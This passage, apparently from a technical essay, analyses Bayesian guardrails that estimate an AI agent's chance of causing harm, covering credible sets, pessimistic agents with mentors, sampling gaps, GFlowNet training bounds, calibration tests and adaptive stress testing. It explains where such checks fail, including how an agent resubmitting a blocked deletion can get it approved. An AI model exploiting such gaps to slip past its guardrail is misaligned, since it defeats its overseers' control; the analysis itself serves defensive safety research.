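| Credible set, α near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
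| Credible set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher up to a point, but early explosions start to reduce it at a threshold of 0.1 |

Explosions are frequent even with the cheating guardrail at a threshold of 0.1, because the small risks it permits add up over 25 steps. The largest-product guardrail is about as cautious as a credible set with a low α, although the game breaks two of the guardrail's assumptions. The observations depend on one another, and different hidden strings can produce identical predictions.

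For middling values of α, the credible set does no better overall than the simpler average, and the guarantee doesn't cover those values. The game satisfies all the premises of Proposition 4.5, but the true string has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the proposition guarantees nothing. The guardrail therefore has its guarantee only when α is close to zero, where it rejects almost every arm.

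The researchers also measured how often the highest harm probability in the credible set was above the true one, in runs where the agent picked arms at random, with no rejections or explosions. For larger values of α, this estimate was too high much more often than the proposition requires, but the overestimates came mostly from safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

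A large α leaves little more than the most probable theory in the set, so taking the worst case adds little caution. A developer who checked only how often the guardrail overestimates risk could miss this, because a guardrail can overestimate the risk of many safe actions and still approve a dangerous one.

### Whether the true theory is a candidate

All of these bounds require the true theory to be a candidate with a prior above zero. If it isn't, the bounds can fail however much data the guardrail collects. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show that the posterior may never converge. Suppose the coin is fair and heads counts as harm, so the true risk is 0.5. The guardrail considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time or that it lands heads 10 percent of the time, and gives them equal priors.

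Each toss multiplies the odds between the two theories by nine in one direction or the other. Once tails lead heads by three, the 10 percent coin has 729 times the weight of the 90 percent coin. The largest-product rule then estimates the risk at 0.1, and so does the credible-set rule unless α is below about 0.0014. A smaller α only delays the problem, because in a long enough series of tosses, tails will repeatedly get far enough ahead to push the 90 percent coin out of the credible set.

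*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post on an online forum, objects mainly to this premise. It argues that developers can't check the premise independently. For a system with open-ended uses, they would have to show that its theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The post also argues that the guarantee has no weaker version to fall back on when the premise is false.

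This is right about the proof, though a guardrail can be safe for other reasons. The maximum only has to come from a theory that predicts at least as much harm as the true one. Suppose the payroll system needs the folder, but the guardrail has only a theory that the accounting system needs it. That theory is false but would still block the deletion. However, nothing guarantees that a false theory will predict enough harm. The paper notes that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth. These are the candidates that predict the data best overall, and they can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

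The usual reply is to consider as many theories as possible. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its results as assuming a "sufficiently broad prior", and LawZero's 2026 design explicitly requires one. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement there by allowing theories written in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They argue that such theories could express every known scientific model, because the Church–Turing thesis holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes a similar argument for a very large class of computable models of the world.

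The candidates also have to be countable, meaning someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Doob's theorem covers almost every true theory drawn from the prior, but it allows exceptions with a total prior of zero. In a countable set, a theory with a positive prior can't be one of those exceptions. If a theory could contain any failure rate between 0 and 1, there would be uncountably many theories, and a smooth prior would give each exact rate a probability of zero.

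*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises this as a second objection but considers the gap mathematically tractable. Computer programs are countable because they are finite strings of symbols, and a guardrail can round failure rates to a fixed number of digits. The true rate may then fall between two rounded values, in which case the true theory is again missing. For theories with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, existing theorems show that the posterior still converges to the true values under suitable conditions, but a theory of a company's servers and staff is unlikely to be that simple.

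### Choosing α without knowing the truth

To get the guarantee, developers have to set α below δ times the true theory's prior. They can calculate the prior of any theory they write down, but they don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess how small its prior might be. The broader the range of theories, the smaller that guess has to be.

Suppose a theory's prior halves with every extra bit in its description, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its prior is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

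A credible set with such a low cut-off includes theories with almost any invented danger. For example, a false theory could copy the true one and add a clause saying that deleting this folder wipes the payroll records. If the clause takes 100 bits, the false theory starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of the true theory's weight. Nobody has ever deleted the folder, so no data can lower that ratio. Even if the true theory ends up with nearly all the posterior, the false theory keeps about 10⁻³⁰, which is far above α. The guardrail therefore blocks the deletion. It would also block any other untried action if a clause of fewer than about 1,000 bits can add a danger from that action to the true theory.

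Cohen and Hutter, whose safety result similarly depends on the true theory's prior, suggest raising it by having a trusted person act for a while and using the posterior from that period as the new prior. If the true theory's weight rises to 0.5, a 95 percent guarantee only requires α to be below 0.025, and theories with a weight of 10⁻³⁰ drop out of the set.

This works well when the early data distinguish the true theory from its rivals, but a hidden danger may leave no trace in the data. Suppose the payroll system does need the folder, and describing this dependency takes 30 bits. The true theory then starts with about a billionth of the weight of an otherwise identical theory without the dependency. If the trusted person never touches the folder and the payroll system leaves no trace of using it, the ratio stays the same. The developers would need an α below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to include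 the true theory, and at that setting theories with invented dangers of similar description length would also enter the set.

If the payroll system writes a log entry each time it reads the folder, the true theory explains those entries and gains weight, while invented theories don't. The worst-case rule therefore works best for dangers that leave evidence before they do damage. The guardrail can protect against a danger that leaves no such evidence only by also guarding against a great many dangers that don't exist.

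### Over-caution and mentors

Blocking the folder deletion has a downside if theory A or B is true. If the posterior weights are accurate and the threshold already reflects both the harm and the downside of blocking, taking the maximum counts the harm twice. Taking the maximum helps when the weights are wrong. For the folder, theory C's weight would have to be about 5.3 percent instead of 1 percent for the average to exceed the threshold. An error of that size seems quite possible for a theory that the data have barely tested.

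Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a remedy for over-caution, an idea that comes from Cohen and Hutter. Cohen and Hutter's agent is itself pessimistic, so it needs no separate guardrail. Starting with the most probable theory, the agent adds theories until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95 percent. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of those theories is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

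Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can also ask a mentor to act in its place. To decide whether to ask, it samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, then calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were true. It asks if this exceeds the worst-case reward of its own plan by more than a random amount, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

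Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. A program must be able to recognize the event within certain limits on time and memory, but the developers don't need to know what the event is.

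The proof uses an invented danger of the kind that makes a guardrail over-cautious. For any event *E* that has never happened, there is a theory that matches the true one until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until *E* happens, no observation can lower this theory's weight relative to the true theory. If the agent's set is large enough to include it, any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes *E* first is at most

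$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w_{\text{true}}}$$

where *w*_true is the true theory's prior and *c*_E is the invented theory's prior divided by the true theory's. If *w*_true is 0.5 and the invented theory takes 30 extra bits, *c*_E is about one in a billion. To keep the probability below 5 percent, the set may leave out only about two parts in 100 billion of the posterior.

The mentor's actions can reduce this caution. If an engineer acting as mentor deletes an unused folder and nothing breaks, a theory that predicts disaster from every such deletion is no longer plausible. But a theory that predicts disaster only from deleting a different folder survives, so the agent may still avoid that folder. The proof that requests for help die away doesn't rule this out, because an agent can match its mentor using actions it already trusts and stop asking long before it learns which other actions are harmless.

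The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, though heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

The mentor in this design takes actions itself rather than just approving or rejecting the agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but is unlikely to carry out such a sequence by accident. A company that sends blocked proposals to an engineer for approval would lose this protection. Letting the engineer do the task in their own way would be safer, but it takes more of the engineer's time, and the theorem doesn't cover harm that the engineer causes.

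The design isn't practical as it stands. The results about performance and requests hold only in the limit, so they give no estimate of how many requests the agent will make in its first year. The calculations are tractable only for very simple sets of theories. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later looked more closely at how much help an agent needs, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent's score in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its overall chance is the product of these scores, so a 99.9 percent chance per round falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks the mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

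The exception is when the mentor comes from a class of policies that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. For such mentors, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose rate of requests and shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero. Cohen and Hutter's result doesn't contradict the general impossibility, because it assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy each have some prior weight, and it sets no limit on the number of requests before they tail off.

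A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), reduces avoiding catastrophe to a standard problem in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which questions to ask. An adversary picks the mentor's policy in advance, and the agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. The same goal can also represent limiting total irreversible damage, which better fits an agent that could lose a few records at a time. These results make the mentor's predictability important for a guardrail, because an engineer who follows learnable rules can eventually be left alone but may have to stay on call indefinitely if their decisions follow no learnable pattern.

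In LawZero's 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues apply the log-odds limit to the posterior's overall harm probability rather than to the maximum over theories, so a dangerous theory raises the estimate only in proportion to its weight. Suppose the answer under review is the folder deletion, and the chance of harm without it is 1 percent. The deletion raises that chance to the average of 1.17 percent, which increases the log-odds by about 0.16. A system with a limit of 1 would let the deletion through, even though theory C predicts a 90 percent chance of harm.

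This keeps one far-fetched theory from blocking every new action, but it gives up the 2024 bound on the true harm probability. The 2026 safety theorem measures harm by the posterior's own predictions, and the paper says its theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

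## What remains of the bound when theories are only sampled

The guarantees for the pessimistic rules assume that the guardrail can consult every theory in the credible set. A guardrail that samples theories can only take the highest harm probability among those it has found. If *I* is the full credible set and *S* is the part of it that turned up in the sample, then

$$\max_{\tau \in S} P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I} P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D)$$

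Leaving a theory out either lowers the maximum or leaves it unchanged. The maximum over all theories is very likely to be at least as high as the true harm probability, but the maximum over a sample may be far below that probability.

### What a missed theory does to each rule

In the folder example, the threshold is 0.05. Theory C has a posterior weight of 0.01, and under it, the deletion has a 90 percent chance of causing harm. A fair sampler that draws 100 theories misses C with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

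| Rule | Estimate with all three theories | Estimate without C |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0117 (approves) | 0.0027 (approves) |
| Largest product | 0.9 (blocks) | 0.02 (approves) |
| Credible set, α = 0.005 | 0.9 (blocks) | 0.02 (approves) |

Without C, both pessimistic rules use theory B, which gives a higher probability of harm than A, but they can't account for a danger that neither theory includes. Drawing 300 theories lowers the chance of missing C to 5 percent, and drawing 459 lowers it to 1 percent. If the sampler can't draw C, the guardrail approves the deletion every time, however many theories are sampled.

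The maximum is also much more sensitive to a missing theory than the average. Losing C lowers the average by 0.009 and the maximum by 0.88. In general, leaving out theories with a combined weight of *m* changes the average by at most *m*, but can lower the maximum from one to almost zero even if *m* is tiny. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

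Deciding which theories belong in the set is also difficult, because the cut-off depends on the combined weight of all the more probable theories. With α = 0.05, the exact set contains only A and B, and the estimate is 0.02. If the sampler missed A, theory C would have a tenth of the remaining weight and would enter the set, raising the estimate to 0.9. An incomplete sample can thus also cause a false veto, though a fair sampler almost never misses a theory as probable as A.

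The guarantee requires a low α, but sampling the set takes more draws when α is lower. By the rule of three, about 3/α draws give a 95 percent chance of finding a theory whose weight is right at the cut-off. For α = 0.005, that is about 600 draws. For the hidden payroll dependency that takes 30 bits to describe, α had to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which means at least about 60 billion draws.

Sampling also weakens the protection against repeated attempts. With the exact credible set, a single bound covers every decision over the guardrail's lifetime. A guardrail that draws 100 new theories for each decision has a 37 percent chance of missing C each time, so an agent that proposes the same deletion five times has a 90 percent chance of getting it through. Developers can reduce this risk by having the guardrail keep every cautious theory it finds and update its weight as data arrive. If the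 first sample contains C, the guardrail then blocks every later attempt as well, so the agent's chance of success falls back to 37 percent.

### Searching for a cautious theory

The guardrail can calculate the prior times the likelihood for any theory it is given, so it can search for plausible theories that predict a high probability of harm instead of relying on chance to sample them. Bengio and colleagues list this search as an open problem because the guardrail would have to do it while the agent waits. They suggest training a network to sample theories at a low or gradually falling temperature, a technique that optimization researchers have used for decades.

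The temperature *T* controls how strongly the sampler prefers high scores. To find the theory for the largest-product rule, the score would be the posterior times the harm probability:

$$\text{probability of drawing } \tau \;\propto\; \bigl[P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

For the folder, this gives the following chances of drawing each theory.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
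| 10 | 30% | 32% | 38% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At a temperature of 1, a set of ten draws misses C less than once in a million tries, while a set of 100 draws from the posterior misses it 37 percent of the time. An annealed search starts at a high temperature, where it moves freely among theories, then lowers the temperature to settle on the best one it has found.

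The score has to include harm, because lowering the temperature of the posterior alone would favour theory A even more. At *T* = 0.5, the sampler would draw C about once in 8,200 draws instead of once in 100.

These percentages describe a sampler that already follows the formula. Training one can leave gaps for the same reasons as before. The search also needs some hint that it is getting closer. Suppose the payroll dependency takes 30 bits to describe, and a description with one wrong bit scores no better than theory A. The search has to guess all 30 bits at once, which takes about a billion tries. If the logs make it plausible that some finance program reads the folder, the search can find that vaguer theory first and then refine it. Finding the full description in three stages of ten bits each takes about 3,000 tries.

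Bengio and colleagues also suggest working with partial theories, because a complete theory of the world would generally be too large for these calculations. They compare partial theories to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. "The payroll system may need this folder at the end of the month" is such a story, and is much easier to find than a full account of the company. But the 2024 bounds apply to complete theories, so this approach would need new bounds.

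Developers could also start the search from theories already written down, such as those in incident reports and lists of known dependencies. The search would then include dangers that engineers had already described, though starting this way wouldn't find new ones.

If the guardrail finds a plausible theory that predicts harm, there are good grounds for a veto, because the maximum over the full set is at least as high as that theory's harm probability. A search that finds no such theory gives only a lower limit on the maximum, and approval requires an upper limit.

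Better search also makes the guardrail more cautious. A credible set with a very low α contains theories with invented dangers for almost any untried action. A guardrail with a poor sampler rarely finds these theories, so it may approve many harmless actions and seem to work well, but it may be missing real dangers for the same reason. If developers improve the search without raising α, the guardrail will find both the real and the invented dangers and block nearly everything.

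### Epistemic caution

In LawZero's 2026 design, the guardrail no longer takes a maximum over theories, so its accuracy depends on how closely the Predictor's answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about answers that are confident when the posterior isn't. For a small number ρ, they define a failure as a query on which the Predictor's answer is within ρ/2 of zero or one, while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same extreme. For an underestimated harm, this means

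$$Q(H \mid x) < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad P(H \mid x, D) > \rho$$

The posterior average for the folder is 0.0117. If ρ is 0.01, an estimate of 0.0027 is a failure, because the average is above ρ and the estimate is below 0.005. The same estimate isn't a failure if ρ is 0.02, because the average is then below ρ.

A Predictor has ρ-epistemic caution if the share of failures among the queries it receives approaches zero as developers use more computing power to train it. If a guardrail has a fixed threshold *C* and ρ is set to 2*C*, any action with an estimate below *C* has a posterior harm probability of at most 2*C*, except on failures. This guarantee would be useful because it limits the underestimate to a factor of about two at the guardrail's threshold.

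In a failure, the estimate is below ρ/2 and the posterior is above ρ, so the error is more than ρ/2. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior, meaning that the share of queries with an error above some limit δ approaches zero and δ also shrinks to zero. Once δ is below ρ/2, the share of failures must approach zero too.

The paper assumes that training converges. It requires a training objective whose only minimum is the exact posterior, but that doesn't show that training gets close to the minimum in a reasonable time. A sampler that never proposes theory C could remain far from the exact posterior.

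An appendix to the paper gives a simpler safety argument based on the same convergence. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, its guardrail approaches the one the exact posterior would give, so the system becomes safe if that ideal guardrail is safe. This argument avoids the main theorem's assumption that training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors, but it doesn't guarantee safety for a Predictor that still has some error when training ends.

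Even if the convergence holds, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. Bengio and colleagues compare this to established scientific theories failing when experiments reach untested conditions. The most important queries for a guardrail may be rare ones. Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous. A Predictor that fails on every dangerous action and no others has a failure rate of one in 10,000. Developers who measured that rate over all proposals could conclude that the Predictor was very cautious, although it would approve every dangerous action it received.

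### Additive and relative margins

For the remaining error, Bengio and colleagues rely on the margin described earlier, which keeps the estimate below the threshold by more than the Predictor's largest likely error. This margin is additive, so it helps little with rare harms. With an error limit of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.000001, the guardrail could never approve anything.

If the guardrail omitted the margin and approved an action with an estimate of zero, the posterior harm probability could be as high as 0.001, a thousand times the threshold. The proof of epistemic caution has the same limitation, because with an error limit of 0.001 it covers only values of ρ above 0.002.

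A rare-harm guardrail needs a limit on the relative error. If the posterior harm probability is never more than *k* times the estimate, then

$$\hat p < \frac{C}{k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le k\,\hat p < C$$

With *k* = 10 and a threshold of one in a million, the guardrail can approve only actions with estimates below one in ten million. In the earlier patch example, the threshold was 0.001, and the estimate was 0.00018 when the sampler missed the backup theory. A tenfold margin lowers the cut-off to 0.0001, so the guardrail would block the patch even though the sampler missed that theory. This is partly luck, because the true figure was about 28 times the estimate, and the patch would have passed with an estimate below 0.0001.

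A sampler that finds no harm returns an estimate of zero, and no finite *k* can raise that to the posterior harm probability if the posterior isn't also zero. Even a fair sampler needs many draws to estimate a small probability with low relative error. If each draw either contains harm or doesn't, the typical relative error is about 1/√(*Np*), where *N* is the number of draws and *p* is the harm probability. Reducing the error to 10 percent requires about 100 harmful draws, or 100 million draws in total if *p* is one in a million.

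LawZero's 2026 guardrail compares log-odds, so a relative margin of error suits it. For small probabilities, multiplying the probability by *k* adds about ln *k* to the log-odds. The rule subtracts one estimate from another, so if each can be wrong by a factor of *k* in either direction, the difference can be wrong by about 2 ln *k*. If developers want to allow an increase of at most 1 in the log-odds, each estimate has to be within a factor of about 1.65 of the posterior, or the margin uses up the whole allowance. An allowance of 5 would accommodate errors of up to about tenfold, but a single answer could then multiply the odds of harm by 148.

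The two errors may partly cancel. If the Predictor overlooks a danger that exists whether or not the system releases the answer, both estimates are too low and their difference may be about right. The errors do not cancel this way when the overlooked danger comes from releasing the answer.

A fixed margin is also the same for every query, although the Predictor is likely to be more accurate on some than on others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a system that gives a confidence interval around each probability and rejects questions for which its answer is unreliable. One possible way to do this is in the 2026 paper, where the Predictor can assign a probability to a statement about the posterior, such as "the posterior harm probability of this deletion is below 0.005". The data and the prior determine whether that statement is true, so any doubt about it comes from limited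 computing power. Bengio and colleagues also mention a separate estimator of the Predictor's error as future work.

Either method could work well when the sampler has found a region but its weight is uncertain, because repeated estimates would vary and the interval would be wide. A missed region may produce no such variation. If the Predictor has never encountered anything like theory C, every sample gives about 0.0027, and the Predictor is likely to assign high confidence to the posterior being below 0.005 when it is in fact 0.0117. An error estimator trained on cases where developers know the right answer would do better only if those cases included similar hidden dependencies.

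### What a low training loss can guarantee

The training loss of a GFlowNet measures relative error. For each path by which the network can build a theory, the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between how often the network follows the path and how often it should. A path that the network follows ten times too rarely therefore gets the same penalty whether the network should follow it one time in ten or one time in a billion.

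Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove how much a low average loss says about the finished sampler. They add the forward and reverse KL divergences between the sampler and its target. For the trajectory balance objective, their theorem implies that

$$\text{forward KL} + \text{reverse KL} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2\,\kappa\,L}$$

Here *L* is the average loss, which includes a factor of one half. Each path has a share of the total disagreement between the network and the target, and a share of the training samples. The coverage ratio κ is the largest ratio of the first share to the second over all paths. It is small if training concentrates on the paths where the network and the target disagree.

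Suppose the average loss is 0.0001. If κ is 1, the two divergences add up to at most 0.028 nats. If the disagreement is on paths that training visits once in a million tries, κ can be about a million and the bound can rise to 28 nats, which is useless. If training never visits such a path, κ is infinite, and Hu and colleagues call the bound "valid but vacuous". Developers can't calculate κ in practice, because they would need to know where the sampler is wrong.

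Even with good coverage, a dangerous error is possible. A limit of 0.028 nats rules out a sampler that draws theory C a hundred times too rarely, because that error alone would contribute 0.046 nats, but it doesn't rule out one that draws C ten times too rarely, which contributes 0.021. For a theory with a weight of one in a million, a hundredfold shortage contributes only about 0.0000046 nats. Ruling that out would require an average loss below about 3 × 10⁻¹², even with κ equal to 1. The loss measures relative error on each path, but the theorem converts it into an average that gives rare theories very little weight.

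Reducing the error also takes a lot of training. Hu and colleagues show that, with uniform coverage, the limit on the divergence falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, down to a floor that depends on what the network can't represent. Well above that floor, making the limit ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly finds that the number of training samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error and with the mismatch between the training samples and the target. Going from an error of 0.001 to one of 0.000001 would take a million times as many samples.

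That mismatch can persist even with some random exploration. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives the example of a GFlowNet that may keep returning to a region it has already learned well.

### Testing an approximate posterior

Statisticians can also check a trained sampler with simulation-based calibration. Many times over, they draw a set of parameters from the prior, simulate data from it, run the sampler on those data, and record each true parameter's rank among the sampler's draws. If the sampler is exact, every rank is equally likely. *Posterior Inference of Hamiltonian Parameters from RIXS Spectroscopy* (2026), a physics paper that uses the method, explains that ranks pile up at both ends when the sampler is overconfident, bunch in the middle when it is too uncertain, and shift toward one end when it is biased.

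To test a guardrail, developers could simulate many companies from the prior, give the guardrail each company's logs, and compare its harm estimates with what the simulated actions do. The main advantage is that the test cases don't come from the sampler under test. If one simulated company in 1,000 has a hidden dependency like the payroll system's, a sample of 3,000 companies has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the guardrail gives a near-zero harm estimate for a deletion that then destroys the payroll records, it may have a blind spot. If the dependency appears in only one company in a billion, the test is very unlikely to find it.

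The physics paper also notes that testing each parameter separately doesn't detect errors in the correlations between parameters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the payroll system needs the folder and a 10 percent chance that the only backup is broken. The chance of losing the records is 10 percent if the two always occur together, but 1 percent if they are independent. A sampler that wrongly treats them as independent would pass a separate test of each fact but underestimate the probability of harm tenfold.

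Another measure, expected coverage, is how often, on average, a region that should contain the true parameters with a given probability, such as 95 percent, does contain them. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) uses it to measure how conservative an approximate posterior is, and calls for algorithms that err on the conservative side. The usual calculation requires the probability density that the sampler assigns to a set of parameters. Some generative models produce samples but not that density, so developers would have to choose a sampler that provides both.

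All of these checks average over many simulated data sets, but a guardrail has to be right about one company. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, distinguishes these global checks from local ones, which test the sampler on specific observed data. Global checks take less computation, but a sampler can pass them and still be wrong about the observed data.

*Posterior SBC* (2025) describes a local version of simulation-based calibration. The paper proposes it because networks trained for amortized inference lack convergence checks like those statisticians use for Markov chain Monte Carlo. The method draws parameters from the approximate posterior for the observed data, simulates new data from them, and runs the sampler again on the old and new data together. This focuses the test on situations that resemble the real one, and a trained network can run the many repetitions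 quickly.

But the test cases now come from the sampler's approximate posterior, so the simulated companies resemble the real one. If the sampler never draws theory C, the method never simulates a company in which C is true, and the sampler can pass just by being consistent about A and B. Tests drawn from the prior can reveal the missing theory, but they may rarely produce a company like the real one.

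### Repairing a sampler and knowing when to stop

When a check finds an error, developers can sometimes correct it by reweighting the draws, giving more weight to theories that the sampler draws too rarely. If C turns up once in 10,000 draws instead of once in 100, they can give each appearance about 100 times the weight. This fails if C never turns up. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) reports data sets for which the trained network's posterior was too far from the true one for reweighting to correct. This did limited damage in that study because the goal was to classify observations into two states, which were distinct enough that biased parameters made little difference. A guardrail could likewise tolerate an inaccurate posterior if every plausible theory implied the same verdict on an action.

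Developers can also correct for having too few draws. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) points out that statisticians usually build a credible set to cover, say, 95 percent of their samples, which isn't quite the same as 95 percent of the posterior. Its method gives a set whose expected share of the posterior is at least the stated level. This accounts for sampling error if the draws come from the posterior, but not for theories the sampler can't reach. Even a set with 95 percent of the posterior could leave out C.

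Developers could also estimate the missing weight directly. For each theory the sampler draws, they would divide its score (the prior times the likelihood) by the probability of drawing it. Xu proves that the average of these ratios equals the total score of the theories the sampler can reach. If the sampler can't reach C, the average would be 99 percent of the full total, so comparing the two would reveal the missing 1 percent. But the full total is the denominator in Bayes' rule, which developers use sampling to avoid computing, so they would need an independent estimate of it accurate to well within 1 percent.

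The comparison also misses theories that the sampler can reach but draws too rarely, because the average then equals the full total. In Xu's experiments, it showed nothing missing even when samplers had misallocated up to 64 percent of the probability. Effective sample size can detect bad proportions but not missing regions, so developers would need both checks.

A simpler test is to search harder and check whether that finds anything new. Xu compared the search for peaks described earlier with one that used a quarter as many starting points. A run passed if the larger search found hardly any more regions or weight, and few regions were reached from only one starting point. Of 60 runs, 16 passed, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. In the remaining run, both searches found the same four of eight regions, and the estimate of the missing share was wrong by 0.29.

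The search relies on derivatives, which theories written as text or code don't have, but the comparison would work for any sampler. A guardrail could draw 100 theories, then 400, and withhold approval if the highest harm probability rises. For the folder, a fair sampler would have only about a 2 percent chance of missing C in all 400 draws.

How well the test works depends on how easily the search reaches a region, whatever the region's weight in the posterior. If each starting point has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a region, 1,024 starting points miss it about 90 percent of the time, and a quarter as many miss it even more often. When both searches miss the region, they agree and the result passes the test, even if the region contains half the posterior.

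## Searching for failures on purpose

A guardrail can run a failure search instead of relying on its sampler to draw a harmful case. The search uses optimization or guided sampling to find cases where the proposed action causes harm, and the guardrail then works out how probable those cases are. For the folder deletion, the search would look for circumstances where deleting the folder destroys records, such as a payroll run that needs the folder.

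Engineers test aircraft and self-driving cars this way. Sometimes they only want to find any failure, which they call falsification. They may also want to find the most likely failure or estimate the total probability of all failures. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) collects methods from several fields.

Finding a failure proves that a failure region exists in the simulator. That alone is a poor reason for a veto, because almost any action can end badly in strange enough circumstances. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. The search therefore has to account for probability.

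### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward, controls the random events in a simulator:

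1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft on converging courses.
2. At each time step, the learner picks a disturbance, such as a sudden turn by one pilot. It either repeats a choice that has brought high rewards or tries one it has used rarely or never.
3. When the path goes beyond those the learner has recorded, random disturbances complete it.
4. The learner adds up the rewards, updates its estimate of how good each choice was, and saves the path if it is the best so far.
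5. The simulator restarts, and the process repeats for a set number of runs.

The reward has three parts:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \ln p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here *R* is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. For aircraft, it is the smallest distance between them during the run. The last line is the logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* in state *s*. These logarithms sum to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so among paths that end in failure, the learner gets the most reward for the most probable one.

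In the folder example, suppose the deletion destroys records if it happens on the last day of the month (one chance in 30) while the backup is broken (one in 50). The logarithms of these probabilities are −3.4 and −3.9, which add up to −7.3, or a probability of one in 1,500. A disk fault that destroys the same records might have a probability of one in 100,000, or −11.5. The learner would favor the path through the broken backup because it is more probable.

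The bonus has to be large enough, because an uneventful month loses almost nothing in log-probability. If *R* + *d* is less than 7.3, the learner gets a higher total by avoiding the failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a learner rewarded for likely moves may make only likely moves and never find a failure. They used a different search algorithm in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian. It found failures without a miss distance to guide it, in cases that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

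Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs each, and found failures in 18 of them. They counted a failure when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs, they found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. Ordinary random simulation found no failures in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

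One of the three-aircraft failures was a real design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they approached one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The researchers also searched for paths where ACAS X failed to resolve an encounter but its predecessor, TCAS, succeeded. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 such paths, and 39 that ACAS X resolved but TCAS did not. This agrees with ordinary simulations that show ACAS X is safer, but the ratio can't replace a comparison of failure rates because it depends on which paths the search happened to reach.

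The failure identified as "most likely" also depends on the search method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures with a higher probability than those found by the tree search used for the aircraft. The true most likely failure is therefore at least as probable as the one tree search finds, and may be more probable.

### Turning found failures into a probability

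Even the most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. Suppose one path to harm has a probability of one in 100,000, and a thousand others each have a probability of one in a million. The total is 0.00101, about a hundred times the probability of the most likely path and just above the patch's threshold of 0.001.

Adding up the probabilities of the distinct failure paths already found gives a lower bound on the harm probability under that theory. To estimate the total, the guardrail can sample mostly near the failures and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If *P*(*z*) is the ordinary probability of a case *z*, *Q*(*z*) the probability with which the guided sampler draws it, and *h*(*z*) its harm probability, the estimate from *N* draws is

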